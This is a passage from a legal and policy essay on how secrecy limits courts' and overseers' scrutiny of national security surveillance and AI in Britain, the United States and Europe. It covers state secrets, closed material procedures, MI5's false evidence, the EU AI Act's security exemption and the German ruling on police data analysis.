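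In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court usually hears only from the government, but it has sometimes criticised the government sharply. An opinion released in 2023 described widespread improper searches by the FBI, including one for information about 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. However, the court learned about the searches through the government's own reporting. It has no general authority over AI. If the NSA collected data abroad under a presidential order instead of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, it would not need this court's approval to collect the data or to analyse it with a model.

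Inspectors general investigate federal agencies from inside and report to Congress. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the one at the Department of Defense. A judge ruled that September that he had broken a law requiring notice to Congress, but did not reinstate them. New inspectors can do the same work, but the dismissals may make them more cautious.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews counter-terrorism programmes, lost even more. Its 2014 report on section 702 was one of the documents Wikimedia used in court, and in July 2024 it held a public forum on AI in counter-terrorism. The following January Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving one member, two short of a quorum. A district judge ruled in May 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful, but the D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling while the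 government appealed. Without a quorum the board cannot issue a report like the one from 2014, so future claimants also have less evidence to establish standing.

### The rules governments set for themselves

In October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, with a public framework that applied to military and intelligence agencies. The framework prohibited them from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or sexual orientation solely from biometric data. It also barred AI from making the final decision on a person's immigration status and required a human to remain involved in actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other high-impact uses, agencies had to test the system, assess its risks and train its operators. They also had to keep an inventory of these uses,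 though not a public one.

Some of the framework's prohibitions added little, such as its ban on using AI to "unlawfully" suppress free speech, which was already illegal. Senior officials could also waive the safeguards for high-impact uses, and the memorandum gave nobody a right to sue. Even so, the framework gave an inspector or a worried employee a written standard for judging an agency's conduct.

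In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum and ordered a review of policies made under it. Revoking the order did not automatically cancel the framework. But a president can change such a framework without asking Congress, and can classify the new version. Hegseth's instruction a year later to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts suggests that the Department of War, at least, no longer wanted limits beyond the law.

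British intelligence agencies have published broader principles. GCHQ said in a 2021 paper on AI ethics that it would use the technology fairly and keep people responsible for decisions. The Data Protection Act 2018 goes further by restricting important decisions about a person that an intelligence service makes solely by automated means, but it contains an exemption where national security requires it. A minister can sign a certificate as conclusive evidence that the exemption applies. Only a person directly affected can appeal against the certificate, so the lawyer would again have to know what had happened to her.

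In 2024, Parliament loosened one control on the agencies' use of large collections of personal information. The agencies had wanted to use these collections more easily, partly to train machine-learning models. Where people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy in the information, an agency can now ask a Judicial Commissioner to approve a category of data, and can then usually authorise individual datasets in that category itself.

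### Is the double black box a new problem?

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes the combination of secrecy and AI in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. The first black box is the national security system, which outsiders cannot see into. The second is an AI model whose users, and often programmers, cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, notes that agencies do most of this work in classified settings.

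Deeks writes that AI will "compound our existing military and intelligence oversight problems". Overseers already struggle to find out whether an agency is obeying the law, whether its decisions are good and who is to blame for a mistake, and she argues that AI makes each of these harder. Standing is certainly an existing problem, and AI changes it very little in principle. The plaintiffs in *Clapper* could not prove that anyone was listening to them, and it would not have mattered whether the listener was a person or a machine.

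The usual remedies for secrecy let a trusted person, such as a tribunal judge or an inspector, see what the public cannot. They assume that some official knows the reason for the decision, which may not be true when the decision relied on AI. If an analyst put a traveller on a watch list because a model gave the traveller a high score, the inspector may find only the score. The analyst could truthfully swear that security was his reason, and so satisfy the test from the GCHQ case, without being able to explain why he thought the traveller was dangerous.

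Human judgment is also opaque. An experienced officer may distrust an informant without being able to say exactly why, and British courts give such judgments a lot of weight. A model is easier to check than an officer in one respect, because an inspector can run it again with a traveller's name or nationality changed and see whether the score changes. This works only if the agency has kept the same version of the model and a record of its inputs.

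AI also makes the legal categories that courts use for surveillance harder to apply. In *Big Brother Watch*, the European court treated the intrusion as growing at each stage, from collecting messages to applying selectors to having analysts examine the results. A language model can read and summarise every message before any analyst opens one. A government might say that the machine had only filtered the lawyer's emails, while she would say that the agency had read them. The American rules for Upstream, as the Fourth Circuit described them, required selectors such as email addresses and did not allow keywords such as "bomb". Unless such a rule is rewritten, it is much easier to get around with a model that can search for a subject without using any particular word.

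Deeks proposes that Congress pass a law on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the covert action statute, and require agencies to report how they use it. She also hopes that allies and technology companies will act as a check, because they know about some secret programmes and have something the government needs. The Anthropic dispute partly supports her, since Anthropic's objections let the public learn what the Department of War wanted from AI. But the government then excluded Anthropic as a supplier, which may discourage other companies from raising doubts.

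## How do courts examine secret evidence, and how reliable has it been?

A claimant who establishes standing may still never see the government's evidence. British and American judges both accept that some evidence has to stay secret. In Britain a judge can often hear that evidence without the claimant present, while in the United States the judge may have to dismiss the claim. Both systems rely on officials to describe secret material honestly, because the people with most reason to dispute those descriptions cannot read the material.

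### From ministers to judges

On 1 June 1939 a new submarine, HMS *Thetis*, sank during diving trials in Liverpool Bay after water came in through the torpedo tubes. Only four of the 103 men on board survived (ObiterJ, 2019, *Notable cases (4)*). A sailor's widow sued the builders, Cammell Laird, and asked for documents that the Admiralty refused to release.

In *Duncan v Cammell Laird* (1942), the House of Lords accepted a minister's refusal to disclose documents. Lord Simon held that the minister's decision was final. A minister could withhold a document if disclosing its contents would harm the country, for instance by damaging national defence. A minister could also withhold a harmless document if it belonged to a class that had to stay secret for the public service to work properly.

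Hardly anyone thought the widow should have been given a submarine's design during a war. Arvind and Stirton (2021) explain in *Legitimacy and the courts* that critics objected to claims to withhold whole classes of documents, and to ministers having the last word. Departments argued that officials would write less candidly if outsiders could read their files. One judge called such a claim, over a report of an accident at a depot, "part of the stupidity we have got into these days". In 1956 a committee of officials rejected a policy of releasing documents whenever that seemed reasonable, partly because a department that released a document in one case would struggle to explain why it withheld the same kind of document in the next.

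In *Conway v Rimmer* (1968), the House of Lords took away ministers' power to decide whether government documents could be withheld from a court. According to the case digest *Duncan v Cammell, Laird and Company Limited (Discovery)*, a probationary police constable who had been cleared of theft was suing over his prosecution, and the Home Secretary would not release police reports about him. The Law Lords held that a judge must weigh the harm of disclosing documents against the harm to justice of withholding them, and may read them privately before deciding. They read the police reports and ordered their release. Lawyers now call the rule public interest immunity.

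The change made much less difference to security cases. Lord Reid said a minister's view must still prevail if judges lacked the experience to weigh the reasons for it. When a claim of immunity succeeds, nobody can use the document, including the judge. That can hide serious wrongdoing by an intelligence agency or leave the agency unable to defend itself against a false allegation.

### Hearing evidence without the claimant

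Men formerly detained at Guantánamo Bay and elsewhere sued MI5 and other parts of the British government, alleging complicity in their detention and mistreatment by foreign authorities. In the UK Supreme Court's *Al Rawi and others v The Security Service and others* (2011), the government asked for a closed material procedure, in which the judge sees secret evidence that the other party does not. A majority of the court refused. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2011), Lord Dyson gave the lead judgment. He thought that only Parliament could make such a large change to an ordinary trial. The government had already settled the men's claims, and ministers complained about having to pay people whose cases they might have defeated.

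Parliament responded with the Justice and Security Act 2013, which allows closed material procedures in civil cases in the High Court and above. The Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), by the retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, explains how they work. The government or another party asks the judge to declare the case suitable. The minister must first consider claiming public interest immunity but does not have to claim it. The judge must be satisfied that someone would otherwise have to disclose material that would damage national security, and that the declaration would help the court decide the case fairly and effectively. A claimant cannot defeat the application simply by arguing that secret hearings are unfair, because judges regard that as an objection to the Act itself.

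The government then asks for permission to withhold particular documents. Under public interest immunity, a judge could in theory decide that justice outweighed the harm of disclosure. Under the Act, the judge must instead prevent any disclosure that would damage national security, unless the human right to a fair hearing requires it. If the judge orders disclosure for that reason, the government can still keep the document secret, but it may have to concede the point or even the case.

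At the trial, the claimant and their lawyers leave the room when the judge turns to the closed evidence. The judge usually writes an open judgment and a closed one, and the claimant can read only the open one. The government has five days to object if it thinks the open judgment reveals too much.

Judges granted most of the 54 applications made in the Act's first five years and rejected a few as unnecessary or premature. The law also requires the judge to review the declaration after the argument about disclosure, but no judge had ever revoked one. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) records 38 applications and 28 declarations in the year to June 2024. The ministry's next report of that name (2026) records 13 applications and 16 declarations, some of which were responses to earlier applications. Judges revoked no declarations in either year.

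These numbers are small for a whole country. Ouseley found no case in which the secret evidence was trivial, and he concluded that the Act was working as Parliament intended. His terms of reference did not allow him to consider whether Parliament should have passed it.

Closed hearings sometimes help the claimant. In 2019, the Campaign Against Arms Trade won a ruling against the government's decisions to license arms exports to Saudi Arabia. Ouseley thought that without the closed material, the court would have presumed that officials had acted properly and the campaigners would have lost. Under public interest immunity, no judge could have used that material.

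The Act has done less for the damages claims that ministers had complained about. Ouseley listed no case in which the government had defended such a claim to trial. Many settled after the judge had dealt with disclosure but before the government had to release anything. Ouseley reasonably argued that both sides could now settle on better information, but the public still did not find out whether the allegations were true. The process can also be very slow. In one Northern Irish claim for wrongful arrest, the police applied for a closed procedure in January 2016 and the court dismissed the case in 2025.

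A company can be in the same position. On security grounds, ministers ordered LetterOne, an investment firm, to sell a British broadband business. The firm challenged the order in the High Court, and the government applied for a closed procedure in April 2023. The judge gave an open and a closed judgment in November 2024. An AI developer that challenged a similar order could win or lose for reasons it was not allowed to read.

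### What a special advocate can do

The Attorney General usually appoints a special advocate for the excluded claimant. This advocate argues that the government should release more of the evidence and challenges the rest in the closed hearing. The advocate can talk freely to the claimant until reading the secret material, but needs permission afterwards. If a secret report places the claimant at a meeting in Leeds, for example, the advocate needs permission to ask her whether she was abroad that week.

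The courts disagreed about whether this was fair. A man known as AF had been under a control order restricting his movements since May 2006. His trial judge, Ouseley, accepted that AF did not know the essence of the case against him but thought the special advocates had protected him well enough. When the case first reached the Law Lords in 2007, Lord Bingham thought nobody could have a fair hearing without knowing enough to answer the accusation. Lord Hoffmann thought special advocates were a sufficient safeguard, because if they were not, a minister would have to choose between exposing secrets and leaving the public unprotected.

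The European Court of Human Rights then took a position close to Lord Bingham's, and nine Law Lords followed that court in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009). UKSC Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF and others* explains that the person must know enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions, even if the supporting evidence stays secret. A hearing is unfair if the open case consists only of general assertions and the government relies decisively on closed material.

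Lawyers call this summary of the allegations a gist, and not everyone is entitled to one. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the Home Office did not have to give one to Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer who claimed that it had discriminated against him by withdrawing his security clearance. The court ruled this way partly because his liberty was not at stake. A company challenging its exclusion from government contracts would probably have a weaker right to a gist than AF had.

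Special advocates have themselves criticised the system. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) sets out the difficulties that 33 of them described for Ouseley's review. Between them, they had worked on every case under the 2013 Act. Ouseley agreed that they urgently needed more support. He also visited the secure library of closed judgments at the Royal Courts of Justice. It had no searchable database, and no special advocate, government lawyer or judge had ever used it.

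McCullough (2024), in *Washed-up*, complains that the UK government replied to Ouseley almost six years after his review fell due. The month before, 25 special advocates had told the Attorney General they would accept no new appointments until the government dealt with the system's defects, according to the Law Gazette. In its reply, the government maintained that closed procedures properly balance open justice with national security. That claim is hard to defend if experienced special advocates refuse to take part, because the balance depends heavily on them.

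### When secrecy ends an American case

In October 1948 an American B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians on board sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force swore that it could not release the report without seriously hampering national security, and refused to show it even to the judge. The judge therefore treated the government's negligence as established and ruled for the widows.

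The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), by six votes to three, and recognised the state secrets privilege. The head of the department must personally consider the matter and then formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. The more the plaintiff needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim of privilege, but a judge should not insist on reading a document if the circumstances already show the danger. Once the judge accepts that secrets are at stake, the plaintiff's need cannot override the privilege. The justices never read the accident report. The widows could still question the surviving crew, and later settled for about three-quarters of what they had won.

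Judges have dismissed other claims entirely. They do this if the claimant cannot prove the case without the secret evidence, if the government needs that evidence for a valid defence, or if a trial would be too likely to expose it. Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, alleged that the CIA had abducted and abused him after mistaking him for somebody else. An American appeals court dismissed his claim in 2007 without deciding whether this had happened. In 2012, in a case against Macedonia, the European Court of Human Rights found his account proved beyond reasonable doubt.

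The privilege can cover facts that the public already knows. Abu Zubaydah, whom the CIA captured in 2002 and tortured in secret prisons, wanted two of its former contractors to give evidence for a Polish investigation into one of those prisons. The European court had already found that the prison was in Poland, but in *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the US Supreme Court held that the contractors' evidence would amount to official confirmation, which could make foreign intelligence services less willing to trust the CIA. It ordered his request dismissed. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissented because he thought the government mainly wanted to avoid further embarrassment.

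Zubaydah also sued the British government for damages. His lawyers agreed to a closed material procedure in January 2021, and the claim was still open in June 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice. The case was slow, but a British judge could read the evidence and decide what British officials had done.

American judges often read classified records in private. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets a judge examine surveillance records without the other side present if the Attorney General swears that disclosure would harm national security. Three Muslim men in California sued the FBI for sending an informant to spy on their religious community, and argued that Congress had replaced the state secrets privilege with this procedure in surveillance cases. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument but left the lower courts to decide whether secrecy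 should end the case.

Withholding classified evidence hurts the government more in criminal cases than in civil cases, where it usually hurts the claimant. Under a 1980 statute, the government can ask the judge for permission to give the defence a summary of a classified document instead of the document itself. If the summary is inadequate and the government still refuses to disclose the document, the judge can dismiss the charge.

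| | Who may read the secret evidence? | Can the judge rely on it? | What happens to the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interest immunity (Britain) | The judge | No | It continues without the evidence, unless a fair trial is impossible |
| Closed material procedure (Britain) | The judge and the special advocate | Yes | The judge decides it, partly in secret |
| State secrets privilege (US) | Sometimes the judge | No | It continues without the evidence, or the judge dismisses it |

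A claimant with a good case should generally prefer the closed procedure, because a judge will see any document that proves the case. But the judge will also see evidence against the claimant that nobody can properly answer. The danger of this depends on how reliable such evidence usually is.

### Evidence that later became public

The *Reynolds* accident report became public in the 1990s, and a daughter of one of the dead men found it on the internet in 2000. It revealed two facts the widows had needed to prove: the Air Force had not fitted heat shields required by its own technical orders, and investigators considered the plane unsafe to fly. The report did not explain how the secret equipment worked.

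The families asked the courts to reopen the case for fraud, but a federal appeals court refused in 2005. It thought the Air Force's statements could have referred to the workings of the B-29, which officials might have wanted to protect early in the Cold War. That is possible, so the report does not prove that anyone lied. But if the original judge had read the report, he could easily have separated the material about the heat shields from anything sensitive.

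In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the government withheld from the Supreme Court evidence that undermined its case. Fred Korematsu had defied a military order that removed people of Japanese descent from much of the West Coast. The general who gave such orders had written a report alleging illegal radio transmissions and signals to enemy ships. The FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had investigated these allegations and found nothing to support them. Justice Department lawyers drafted a footnote to warn the Court, but it became much vaguer after the War Department objected. The Court upheld Korematsu's conviction by six votes to three.

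Researchers found the drafts in government archives in the early 1980s, and a judge set aside the conviction in 1983. In 2011 Neal Katyal, the acting Solicitor General, acknowledged that his wartime predecessor had also failed to tell the Court about a report in which naval intelligence had concluded that only a small percentage of Japanese Americans posed a potential threat. The Court had therefore deferred to a claim that the government's own specialists disagreed with.

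In June 1971 the government tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Solicitor General Erwin Griswold gave the Supreme Court a sealed list of items whose publication, he said, would cause grave harm. The Court ruled for the newspapers six to three. In 1989 Griswold wrote that he had "never seen any trace of a threat to the national security" from the publication, and that officials who overclassify documents are mainly worried about embarrassment.

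Griswold's admission is striking because he had made the claim himself, but it is slightly weaker evidence than it appears. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the history, had held back the volumes on peace negotiations, which were among the government's main concerns, so publication did not test the whole prediction. Still, the government had asked for an order against publishing the material the newspapers did have, and Griswold could later find no harm from it.

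### Checking the files on surveillance

American judges approve foreign intelligence surveillance after hearing from the government alone, so they depend on the FBI to include facts that weaken its case. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. An FBI lawyer had also altered an email to say that Page had not been a source for another agency. The lawyer later pleaded guilty, and the department conceded that the last two applications had not justified the surveillance. Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the FBI to open the investigation.

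Page's case was unusually controversial, so Horowitz next examined 29 other applications from eight FBI offices. FBI rules required each application to have a file supporting every factual statement in it. In March 2020, Horowitz reported that the FBI could not find the files for four of the applications. In all of the other 25, his auditors found apparent errors or statements that the file did not support, an average of about 20 per application.

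An unsupported statement may still be true, and many of the errors were small. After its own review, the Justice Department reported to the surveillance court 209 errors in the 29 applications, only four of which it considered material. The department was judging its own work and had a reason to call errors minor. Even so, the audit is better evidence of widespread carelessness than of widespread deception.

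### What MI5 told the judges

The High Court's judgment in *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* (2025) gives the most detailed recent British example. In 2022 the BBC wanted to report that an MI5 agent, known as X, was a dangerous extremist who had abused two partners. One partner, "Beth", said he had used his work for MI5 to terrorise and control her. The Attorney General asked for an injunction to stop the broadcast. A senior MI5 officer, Witness A, stated that MI5 had neither confirmed nor denied to the BBC journalist Daniel De Simone that X was an agent.

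This evidence was false. MI5's head of communications had told De Simone in June 2020 that X was an agent, to persuade him to leave X out of a story. The MI5 official had authority to disclose this and repeated it in several long telephone calls. The judge relied on the false evidence when he allowed a closed material procedure and decided what to withhold from the BBC.

The special advocates were suspicious and asked MI5 for its notes of the conversations. MI5 replied that nobody had made any and that it had no policy requiring them for all such calls. In fact, its policy required staff to write up every contact with the media, and the head of communications later said that he had almost certainly made notes. MI5 also treated the lack of a record as proof that he had not confirmed anything about X. De Simone could have corrected this immediately, but nobody could show him the questions and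 answers because they were secret.

Inspectors working for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner came even closer to the truth. In August 2022 they found a document authorising the disclosure, and in February 2023 they concluded in a draft report that the disclosure had taken place. After MI5 denied this, the inspectors changed their conclusion. The truth came out only after De Simone produced his notes and a recording in late 2024. By then MI5 had used the same false evidence against Beth in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

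Two investigations for MI5 concluded that nobody had deliberately misled the court. In July 2025 the High Court said it could not rely on either, because the investigators had not asked De Simone what he knew. It called for a new investigation under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. The commissioner's office, which MI5 had also misled, acknowledged the recommendation that day (IPCO, 2025). BBC's *Judges order 'robust' inquiry into MI5 false evidence* says that MI5 "lied", but the judges did not decide whether anyone had misled the court deliberately.

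They also accepted that the falsehood did not settle whether the injunction was justified. The BBC had planned to name X, and in 2022 the judge allowed it to broadcast the story but not his name. The BBC did not ask the court to lift that ban after the false evidence came to light, and MI5 may have been right that naming him would be dangerous, even though its evidence about its own conduct was false.

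### How typical are these failures?

These examples are a selected sample, drawn from more than eighty years and two countries. Officials regularly give evidence in security cases, and accurate affidavits rarely get written about. A handful of scandals therefore doesn't show that most security evidence is false.

Letting every claimant read the evidence would also sometimes endanger people who had done nothing wrong. In 2003, a Northern Irish judge explained why governments refuse to say whether someone is an informer. Confirming it could get that person killed. If the government denied it for one person, refusing to comment on the next would look like confirmation. Informers who feared exposure would stop providing information.

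But the selection also leaves out failures that nobody discovered. The *Reynolds* report became public because the Air Force eventually declassified it, and the truth about *Korematsu* because researchers searched the archives. MI5's evidence was discredited because a journalist had kept a recording. Where nobody outside the government has an independent record, a false statement will probably never be exposed. Horowitz's audit partly avoids this problem because he did not wait for a leak, but it covered only 29 applications from one agency, so it cannot show how often secret evidence misleads courts in general.

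Many of these failures concerned facts that someone could have checked, such as whether a plane had heat shields or what an official said on the telephone. An agency's expertise in judging danger gives no special reason to trust its account of a telephone call, so a judge can accept the agency's prediction and still require proof of the underlying facts. In California, Anthropic could correct the Department of War's technical claims because the government had filed its record publicly. In a closed hearing, a special advocate would have needed to know enough about AI to spot the same mistakes.

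The High Court wrote that judges should respect security assessments only if they can have confidence "without reservation" in how agencies prepare and present them, and that officials must follow the ordinary rules of evidence. The person who knows the facts should give the evidence, or the agency's witness should name that person and describe any checks on the account. Under these rules, Witness A would have had to admit that he was relying on another officer's memory of telephone calls made nineteen months earlier. Judges could also have asked for this information in the GCHQ case, where Sir Robert Armstrong gave evidence about other people's reasons. Following these rules would not require the government to publish secrets, because a judge can receive the names in a closed hearing.

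## How do European and Indian courts limit security exemptions, including those in AI laws?

British and American judges usually consider a security claim when someone challenges a particular decision, whereas the European Union's legislators wrote a security exemption into the AI Act of 2024. Article 2(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2*, excludes AI systems so far as people supply or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether a public body or a private company does the work. The article also leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged.

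The exclusion also covers the output of some systems that never reach the European market, according to an EU document on EU Monitor. A French intelligence agency could therefore query a model in America and use the answers for security work without bringing the model under the Act.

Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help judges interpret it, but they do not create duties on their own. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* gives the reasons for the AI Act's exclusion of military and national security uses, including that EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law already governs military activity.

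### One product, two customers

Suppose a company in Lyon sells a document-analysis system built on a language model to hospitals and to an intelligence agency. The company must make the system comply with the EU AI Act because it does not sell the system exclusively for security purposes. The agency's use is still exempt. If the agency lends the system to police officers for ordinary criminal investigations, the Act covers that use, and under recital 24 the police must ensure that the system complies.

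The company could also train a separate version that refuses fewer requests and sell it only to the agency, and the Act would not apply to that version. This exclusion gives suppliers a reason to build a separate version, which would be subject to the fewest rules and which outsiders would know least about. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou goes further and concludes that suppliers serving both markets will have to develop at least two types of system. That seems too strong, since an agency can buy the ordinary one. It is also unclear how the exclusion applies to a model with no product built around it, because Article 2(3) refers to AI systems and the Act regulates general-purpose models separately.

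The Act does cover police and border guards, so a government has an incentive to describe their work as national security. The EU's top court has defined national security as protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests from seriously destabilising activities, such as terrorism. Vogiatzoglou points out that EU law defines public security in much the same way. The court distinguishes the two by how serious and specific the threat is, and a company can hardly know that when it puts a product on the market.

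### A treaty that is not in force

The Council of Europe (2024), the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, has opened its own treaty on AI for signature. Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities related to its national security interests. Article 3(4) excludes national defence entirely.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security provision, Article 3(2), a "blanket exemption". It covers activities "related to" national security, which is looser than the AI Act's "exclusively". But it applies on the understanding that states will still obey international human rights law and respect their democratic institutions. The Council of Europe's explanatory report adds that security activities that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law and be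 necessary and proportionate. It also keeps dual-use systems within the treaty so far as their makers intend them for other purposes. The treaty would therefore cover the Lyon company's sales to hospitals, but France could exclude the agency's use. However, the report is not an authoritative interpretation, and the human rights duties it describes mostly bind these states already.

The treaty is not yet in force, so it binds nobody. The Council of Europe explains that five parties must ratify it, including at least three of the Council's member states, and then at least three months must pass. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, including Britain and the United States. Only the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member state, had ratified it. Even with four more ratifications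 the next day, the treaty could not have come into force before February 2027.

### What an exemption leaves in place

An exemption from an AI law removes only the duties in that law. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply. The Convention has no general exclusion for national security, and people can sometimes challenge a secret surveillance law at the European Court of Human Rights without proving that they were watched. EU data protection law has its own security exclusion, but Vogiatzoglou argues that the law still applies when an agency's AI system uses personal data first collected by an internet company or the police.

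The AI Act's national security exemption still matters. The Act may require a supplier to assess risks and keep technical records before anyone uses a system, and a regulator can inspect those records. A human rights claim usually comes later and needs a claimant. If a security agency's system is exempt, judges may have to examine it without the records a hospital's supplier would have had to keep.

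### When the state gives orders to a company

On 6 October 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg, which is separate from the human rights court in Strasbourg, decided several cases on how far EU privacy law limits security measures. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal had referred *Privacy International*, which concerned secret directions that had made telecoms companies hand over communications data in bulk. Britain had already left the EU, but EU law still applied there until the end of the year. *La Quadrature du Net* and a related Belgian case concerned laws that made companies keep records of all their customers' communications and locations.

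The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020) explains that a law requiring companies to keep data or pass it to an intelligence agency falls within the EU's directive on electronic privacy, even if its purpose is national security. The court rejected several governments' argument that EU law did not apply because the EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Such a law must therefore be proportionate and respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. If an agency intercepts messages with its own equipment and places no duty on a company, the directive does not apply, and people have to rely on national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

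The judges ruled that a state may not require companies to give its intelligence agencies everyone's traffic and location data. It may require them to keep such data for a limited time if it faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". A court or independent body must be able to check that the threat exists, and its decision must be binding.

French law also required companies to check their customers' data automatically for signs of terrorism. The Court of Justice of the European Union treated this analysis as a particularly serious interference in its own right, and allowed it only under the same kind of threat. The criteria had to be reliable and non-discriminatory, and a person had to re-examine each match before the authorities acted against anyone. The judges wrote these conditions for fairly simple programs, but the conditions suit a language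 model that flags suspicious messages at least as well.

A European government that ordered an AI developer to send it every user's conversations would therefore have a weak legal case. A chatbot may not count as an electronic communications service under the directive, which mainly concerns messages between people. But the court interpreted the EU's General Data Protection Regulation the same way when it ruled on blanket orders to internet access and hosting companies, and a developer that stores users' chats clearly processes personal data.

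These rulings are harder to apply to a demand for a model's weights, because weights are not ordinary records about identifiable people. The developer might have to rely on national laws protecting property or business secrets. If the government ordered it to alter a public chatbot, the developer could argue that the AI Act still applied, since a chatbot that people use for homework or shopping is not used exclusively for national security. The government would probably reply that the Act must not affect its powers over security, and no court has settled the question.

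The distinction between states compelling companies and states acting alone also leaves a large gap. An agency that buys a model, installs it on its own computers and uses it on messages it intercepted itself places no duty on the developer, so the rulings would do little for the people whose messages it already had. They would still protect the developer's customers if a state ordered the developer to hand over their chats.

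According to Vogiatzoglou, the AI Act's exclusion arguably contradicts the 2020 rulings by covering private companies as well as the state. She thinks the rulings would override the Act because they rest partly on the EU's treaties. That is uncertain, since the judges were interpreting older laws whose exclusions referred to activities of the state, and legislators can generally give a new law a narrower scope. Either way, the exclusion does not cancel the older privacy laws.

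### The essence of the case

ZZ, who has French and Algerian nationality, had lived in Britain for 15 years and had eight children with his British wife. The Home Secretary cancelled his right of residence in 2005, while he was in Algeria, and officials refused him entry the following year. The Special Immigration Appeals Commission was satisfied that he had been involved with the Armed Islamic Group, an Algerian terrorist organisation, in the mid-1990s, but gave its main reasons only in a closed judgment. It acknowledged that ZZ had learned little of the case against him, and nothing about "the critical issues".

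In *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a government withholding its full reasons for a decision must prove that disclosing them would endanger security. Judges may not presume that the government's reasons for secrecy exist and are valid, and must examine all the facts and law independently. If they find no need for secrecy and the government still refuses to disclose its reasons for the decision, they must decide the case on what the claimant has seen.

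Even if secrecy is necessary, the claimant must learn the essence of the grounds. The supporting evidence may stay secret, for instance if disclosing it would endanger someone's life or expose a method of investigation. The judges must then consider whether to give the evidence less weight because the claimant could not answer it.

When the case returned to England, the Court of Appeal accepted that confidentiality could affect how the government conveyed the essence but could not justify withholding it, according to Inner Temple Library's *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014). This right is firmer than the one in British domestic law, where the Supreme Court had refused a summary of the allegations to an immigration officer who lost his security clearance.

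ZZ relied on his right as an EU citizen to move between member states. An AI developer could make a similar argument if an order against it fell within EU law, because the Charter also gives companies a right to an effective remedy. But learning the essence of the grounds for the order may not help the developer much. If it learned only that its staff had links to a hostile state, it would struggle to answer without names or dates.

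### Germany and Palantir's software

German judges limited a police AI power without needing secret evidence. Police in Hesse used hessenDATA, a platform that links previously separate databases and searches them together. It runs on Gotham, a program from the American company Palantir. Even a witness to a road accident could appear in the analysis, according to *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, a page by GFF, the civil liberties group behind the legal challenge. Hesse's police used the power thousands of times a year. Hamburg had a very similar law but had not yet used it.

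In *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that automated analysis could help the police find signs of serious crime that they might otherwise miss. But it held that both laws violated people's right to control information about themselves, mainly because the laws let police analyse data as a precaution against listed crimes, some of them preparatory acts, without facts pointing to an identifiable danger.

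The laws also placed almost no limits on which data the police could include or what methods they could use. They allowed self-learning systems and predictions about which people might be dangerous. Hesse explained that its police worked more cautiously, and nobody yet had the technology for unlimited analysis. The judges still reviewed what the laws permitted. According to bidt, a Bavarian research institute, Hesse used only an algorithm, but the court set its standards on the premise that AI would be used.

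The judges required stricter limits the more deeply an analysis intrudes on people's lives. The intrusion grows with the amount of data, the risk of error or discrimination, and the difficulty of tracing how the software made a connection. Police may use the most intrusive methods only to protect particularly weighty interests, such as life or liberty, and only when the danger is identifiable. If a law restricts the data and methods so tightly that officers learn no more than they could have found slowly by hand, they may only need to respect the purpose for which they first collected the data.

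The court struck down Hamburg's provision immediately but let Hesse keep using its own until 30 September 2023 at the latest. In the meantime, officers needed facts suggesting that someone had committed a particularly serious crime and that similar crimes would follow. They had to explain each use in writing and could not include data from phone taps, bugged homes or informants.

GFF has brought new complaints against Hesse and Bavaria, and argues that Hesse's new law still leaves essential rules for the police to set. In February 2026 the court declined to hear a complaint about North Rhine-Westphalia, which had extensively amended its law a few months earlier. The state's police may still use Gotham. The 2023 judgment did not decide what intelligence services may do, but Germany's constitution binds them too.

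### India's sealed envelopes

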